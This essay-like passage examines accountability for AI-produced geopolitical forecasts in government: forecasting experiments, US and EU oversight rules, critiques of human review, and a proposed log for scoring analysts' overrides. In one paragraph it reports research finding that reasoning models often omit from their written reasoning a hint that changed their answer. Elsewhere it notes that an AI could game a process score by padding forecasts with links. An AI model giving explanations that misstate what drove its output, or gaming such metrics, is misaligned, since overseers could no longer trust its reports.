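When a forecast goes badly wrong, someone in government has to answer for it, and it's less obvious who that should be if a machine produced the forecast. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. In forecasting, people use the word for three demands. A forecaster may have to explain how they reached a probability, be scored once the outcome is known, or face the consequences if a government acts on the forecast and regrets it.

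An analyst can be scored, explain a forecast and face consequences for it. A machine is easier to score, because it can answer thousands of questions and has no reputation to protect by being vague. It can also write an explanation, although this may not describe how it produced the forecast. It can't face consequences, though an agency can switch it off or cancel the supplier's contract. The official who kept an embassy open still has to answer for that decision.

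### Blame for one kind of error

The threat of blame doesn't necessarily make people forecast better. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics blamed American agencies for failing to connect the dots before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for connecting too many when they judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that has just missed an attack starts to issue warnings on weaker evidence, which produces false alarms. Critics then blame it for these, so it demands stronger evidence and becomes more likely to miss the next attack. Tetlock and Mellers call this cycle "accountability ping-pong".

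They illustrate it with an agency that tries to tell unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones. The evidence for the two types overlaps, so some errors are unavoidable, but the agency can choose which kind to make. Suppose it assesses 100 regimes of each type, and the warning signs follow a bell curve centered one standard deviation higher for unstable regimes. A more skilled agency has evidence that separates the two types by one and a half standard deviations.

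| Agency | Unstable regimes missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently blamed for a false alarm | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Recently blamed for a miss | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| More skilled, recently blamed for a false alarm | 31 | 16 | 47 |
| More skilled, recently blamed for a miss | 7 | 50 | 57 |

Blaming the less skilled agency only leads it to replace 34 misses with 34 false alarms, or the reverse. Greater skill reduces misses without adding false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers therefore want agencies to score their forecasts and use the scores to test how they select, train and reward analysts. They admit that nobody knew how much more accurate the agencies could become, and they warn that blame gives an agency a reason to hide its record, because publishing it gives critics more to attack.

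Officials who decide when an AI's forecasts should trigger a warning fear blame, even though the AI doesn't. After a missed attack, they might lower the threshold for a warning from a 10% probability to 3%, and the public would see only that the agency now issues more warnings. If the agency keeps a record of the original probabilities, an outsider can tell whether the forecasts changed or only the threshold did.

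### Judging method or results

An agency could judge its forecasters on how they work, on how accurate they are, or on both. The Good Judgment Project compared these options between August 2014 and June 2015, the last year of its tournament. It gave 1,850 volunteers the same training and then randomly assigned them to three kinds of accountability:

- Under process accountability, volunteers got a monthly score out of 100 for good practice. Half of it came from activity, such as how often they updated a forecast and how many links they cited, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. Accuracy didn't count.
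- Under outcome accountability, only their Brier scores counted.
- Under hybrid accountability, process and accuracy counted equally.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on 135 questions. They also showed the volunteers' written reasons to other forecasters and recorded how often readers then changed their own forecasts.

| Judged on | Brier score of the average forecast (lower is better) | How often readers changed their forecast |
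|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |
| Outcome | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.15 | 9.9% |

The process group was significantly less accurate than the outcome and hybrid groups, and by most measures it fell further behind the outcome group as the season went on. The gaps were smaller for individual forecasters, and the researchers found no significant difference between the outcome and hybrid groups. Another group, whom nobody judged, scored 0.205, but that comparison is weaker because those volunteers were not randomly assigned and had no training.

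People who had to defend their method wrote more persuasive reasons. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate about 85% of the time, but the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the reasons. An agency that wants both good forecasts and reasons that colleagues will use has some grounds to judge people on both.

The process score was fairly crude, since it rewarded clicks on news stories, and a better one might have produced better forecasts. The volunteers also had no careers at stake, and those judged on outcomes got an accuracy score about three times a month. An agency that forecasts ten years ahead can't give its analysts that kind of feedback, so it has to judge them mostly on method.

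Judging an AI forecaster by a process score like this would be a mistake, because the forecaster could easily add links and comments to every forecast without becoming more accurate.

### What the rules require

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to the agencies' public web page, *IC Analytic Standards*. Under the directive, reports should describe their sources and methods, explain what makes their main judgements uncertain, and assess plausible alternatives, which matter most when an unlikely event would have a large impact.

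Analysts must also express likelihood in fixed terms, each with a range of probabilities. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%. This should prevent the worst confusion found in the reports of 2012 to 2014, when two readers could differ by 50 percentage points about what a report meant. But the ranges are too wide for some decisions. The embassy that should take precautions when the risk of attack is above 2% couldn't tell from "almost no chance" whether the forecast was 1% or 3%. The ranges also make scoring imprecise. If a "likely" event happens, the forecast's Brier score could be anything from 0.04 to 0.20.

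Each agency has to review its reports against these standards. One standard is accuracy, which includes not avoiding difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. But the directive doesn't require anyone to calculate a score. It is mainly a form of process accountability, and the tournament experiment suggests that agencies would forecast better if they were also judged on results. The directive doesn't mention AI, but an analyst who relied on an AI forecaster would presumably have to list it among the report's methods and describe its reliability.

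President Trump set the current American policy on AI in national security on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced President Biden's memorandum and directs agencies to adopt AI faster. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting its obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. That accountability doesn't cover the accuracy of forecasts, and the public text doesn't require a person to approve forecasts. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties.

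Two of the memorandum's technical requirements bear on forecasting. AI systems must be "controllable", meaning that somebody can monitor their operation and outcomes and correct them. For a forecasting system, this would naturally include scoring its forecasts against what happened. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge, since an undisclosed change could make the system's track record out of date. More detailed rules on governing AI in national security systems were due by 3 September, but a news search found no sign of them. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the rules may be secret.

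The Department of Homeland Security has its own AI directive, which also covers its intelligence offices. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the version issued in September 2026 requires human oversight when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, for example on health, safety or critical infrastructure. That would probably include a forecast that led the department to close a port, but not one that only appeared in a briefing. The directive still forbids staff to make arrests or deny benefits solely because of an AI output. However, the department's chief AI officer can now waive any of its requirements if the exception is documented and complies with the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that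 a rule isn't binding if it includes a way to suspend it.

The European Union's AI Act has a more detailed requirement, but it covers little geopolitical forecasting. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. But Article 2 excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include forecasting coups or wars. A European intelligence service could therefore issue an unchecked AI forecast without breaching Article 14.

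### Who makes the decision

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, argued at a conference in June 2026 for requiring a human decision before anyone acts on a prediction. She wants prediction "to take me up to the point of decision" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026), after which a person would use judgement and take responsibility. She compared this requirement with the control of autonomous weapons.

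Kayyem reasons from disaster management, where she measures success by the harm avoided. Even if a disaster can't be prevented, keeping deaths to 4,000 instead of 100,000 counts as success. An official can't tell from the probability of a disaster which response would save the most lives. The public can question officials and remove them from office, which gives officials a reason to ask whether a forecast fits the situation. If it doesn't seem to, a person can pause and ask for more information, whereas an automatic trigger would act anyway.

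Requiring a human decision adds a delay that matters little when a government has days to respond, but more if a missile may land in ten minutes. Most of the forecasts discussed here concern events weeks or months away, so delay is seldom a good reason to remove the person from the decision.

A better objection is that people are bad at the oversight the rules assign them. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded from the available research that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to algorithms that are wrong and overrule ones that are right. He also argued that promising human oversight does harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

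A memo on federal hiring illustrates his second point. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that an AI output is generally not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it. The use then usually falls outside the "high-impact" rules, so the agency doesn't have to test the tool before deployment or monitor it for harm. This is reasonable if the review is thorough, but a cursory sign-off is a poor substitute for testing.

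An official who has two hours to approve 500 forecasts has about 14 seconds for each, too little for a thorough review. The CIA's plans could also weaken human review, though less obviously. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft and edit judgements but wouldn't do the thinking. An analyst who starts from a persuasive draft may find it hard to tell how much of the reasoning is their own.

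In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After a failure, the person can absorb the blame and so protect the technology. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots had to control an aircraft that automation normally flew. The pilots received much of the blame, although the automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

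These objections are strongest against a rule that someone must approve each of the machine's numbers, because a minister usually can't tell whether a 3% risk should really be 2%. They are weaker against a rule that a person must decide what to do, because the minister can judge whether reducing that risk justifies closing a visa office. They still apply in part, since a minister who expects to be punished for ignoring any warning has little real choice.

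Dividing the responsibility would be fairer. The minister should answer for what they did with the forecast. The agency head who bought the system, tested it and kept using it should answer for its accuracy. An analyst should answer for a number only if they had the time, information and authority to change it.

### Whether a machine's reasons explain its forecast

A minister who asks why a forecast is 15% might want to know what caused the system to produce that number, what evidence supports it, or how the situation works. An AI forecaster can write an answer to all three questions, but its explanation of what caused it to produce the number is the least reliable.

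*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models report what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the answers. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models are now old and the questions weren't forecasts, so current forecasting systems may do better or worse. But the backtests described earlier found a similar pattern on forecasting questions. Models kept much of their advantage from knowledge of later events, while their explanations almost never referred to it.

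People don't have reliable access to the causes of their own judgements either, and in the tournament the more persuasive reasons were no more helpful. But an agency can test a machine's reasons in a way that it can't test an analyst's. Suppose a system forecasts a 15% chance that a government will fall this month, and its stated reason for the low number is that parliament is in recess. The agency can change only that fact in the articles given to the system, run it ten times with each version, and compare the average forecasts. If the average stays at 15%, the recess probably wasn't what kept it low. The agency can't repeat the forecast this way with an analyst, who would remember the original articles.

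Written reasons can be useful even when they don't describe how the system reached its number. An analyst can check whether the sources exist, whether they support the claims and whether the argument leaves anything out. Directive 203 sets much the same standards for a report. If the argument passes these checks, an official can adopt it as their own justification, but they should present it as an argument for the forecast, not as a record of how the machine produced it.

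Policymakers may find explanations of how a situation works more useful than forecasts. The Institute for Progress quotes the superforecaster Michael Story, who recounts that Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister during the pandemic, said some of the most useful material he received was qualitative explanations of what was going on, rather than forecasts. Such an explanation might cover how a virus spreads and what could slow it. Officials can judge it on its merits, whether a person or an algorithm wrote it.

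### Keeping a log of overrides

Green proposed that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. A forecasting unit can collect this evidence as it goes along:

1. The analyst records a probability and a brief reason before seeing the machine's forecast.
2. The analyst then sees the machine's forecast and its reasons.
3. The agency issues the machine's number unless the analyst overrides it. To do so, the analyst picks a type of reason from a fixed list and explains it in a sentence or two.
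4. Once the outcome is known, the agency scores the analyst's first estimate, the machine's forecast and the issued forecast.

None of the trials described earlier tested this whole arrangement, but analysts under it are judged on both their reasons and their results, as the tournament's hybrid group was.

If the machine said *m*, the agency issued *f*, and the outcome *x* was 1 or 0, the gain from an override is

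(*m* − *x*)² − (*f* − *x*)².

A positive gain means the override improved the Brier score. Suppose analysts made 100 overrides, each raising the machine's forecast from 30% to 50%. When the event happened, the gain was 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. When it didn't, the gain was 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16. The overrides helped overall if more than 40 of the 100 events happened.

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Events that happened | Average gain |
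|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst had secret information | 30 | 18 | +0.080 |
| The machine had misread the question or used bad data | 20 | 12 | +0.080 |
| The analyst thought the case was different | 50 | 13 | −0.056 |
| All overrides | 100 | 43 | +0.012 |

The overrides gained 0.012 on average, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.05, so an agency that looked only at the bottom row couldn't tell whether its analysts were helping. The breakdown shows that overrides based on secret information probably helped (0.01 to 0.15), while those made because the analyst thought the case was different probably did harm (−0.10 to −0.01).

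These intervals assume that the events were independent, but ten overrides about the same war would not be. The agency should also set the list of reasons in advance and check any pattern against the next batch of overrides, because one of several categories can easily look bad by chance.

The agency should treat each row of the table differently. When analysts thought a case was different, the event happened 26% of the time, even less than the machine's 30%. The agency should stop issuing those overrides but still record what the analysts would have said, in case their judgement improves or the machine gets worse. When analysts had secret information, the event happened 60% of the time, so they should have raised the forecast further. Overrides that correct the machine's mistakes are worth keeping, but the agency should also report those mistakes to whoever maintains the system.

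Some overrides fail because they go too far. If 38 of the 100 events had happened, analysts would have been right to raise the forecast, but raising it from 30% to 50% would have been slightly worse than leaving it alone. The best forecast would have been 38%, an increase of 8 points instead of 20, so the agency should cut similar adjustments to 40% of their size. In a real log, where the forecasts vary, the formula for the best weight on a second forecaster gives the right fraction.

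The agency also has to check the machine forecasts that nobody overrode. Suppose an analyst first gave a coup 40%, saw that the machine said 5%, and left the machine's number unchanged. If the coup happens, the list of overrides won't show that the analyst gave up a much better forecast. Comparing analysts' first estimates with the machine's forecasts on these questions shows whether they defer to the machine too easily. The agency should mark any forecast that led the government to act and leave it out of the scores, because the action may have changed the outcome.

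Analysts won't override the machine's forecast when they should unless it's safe for them to do so. Tetlock told the June conference that prominent forecasters have little reason to give explicit numbers, because "the best they can do is tie". A log of overrides could create the same problem, since an analyst who never overrides always ties with the machine and can blame it for any failure. If managers punish single overrides that turn out badly, even analysts with good secret information will leave the machine's forecast alone. Managers should therefore judge analysts on their average gain in accuracy over many overrides, and also count the good first estimates they abandoned.

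Someone also needs to check on the managers, because they could easily hide a log that shows their analysts or their expensive new system doing badly. ODNI already has to prepare the findings of its report reviews for Congress. It could include the totals from each agency's log without revealing the individual questions.
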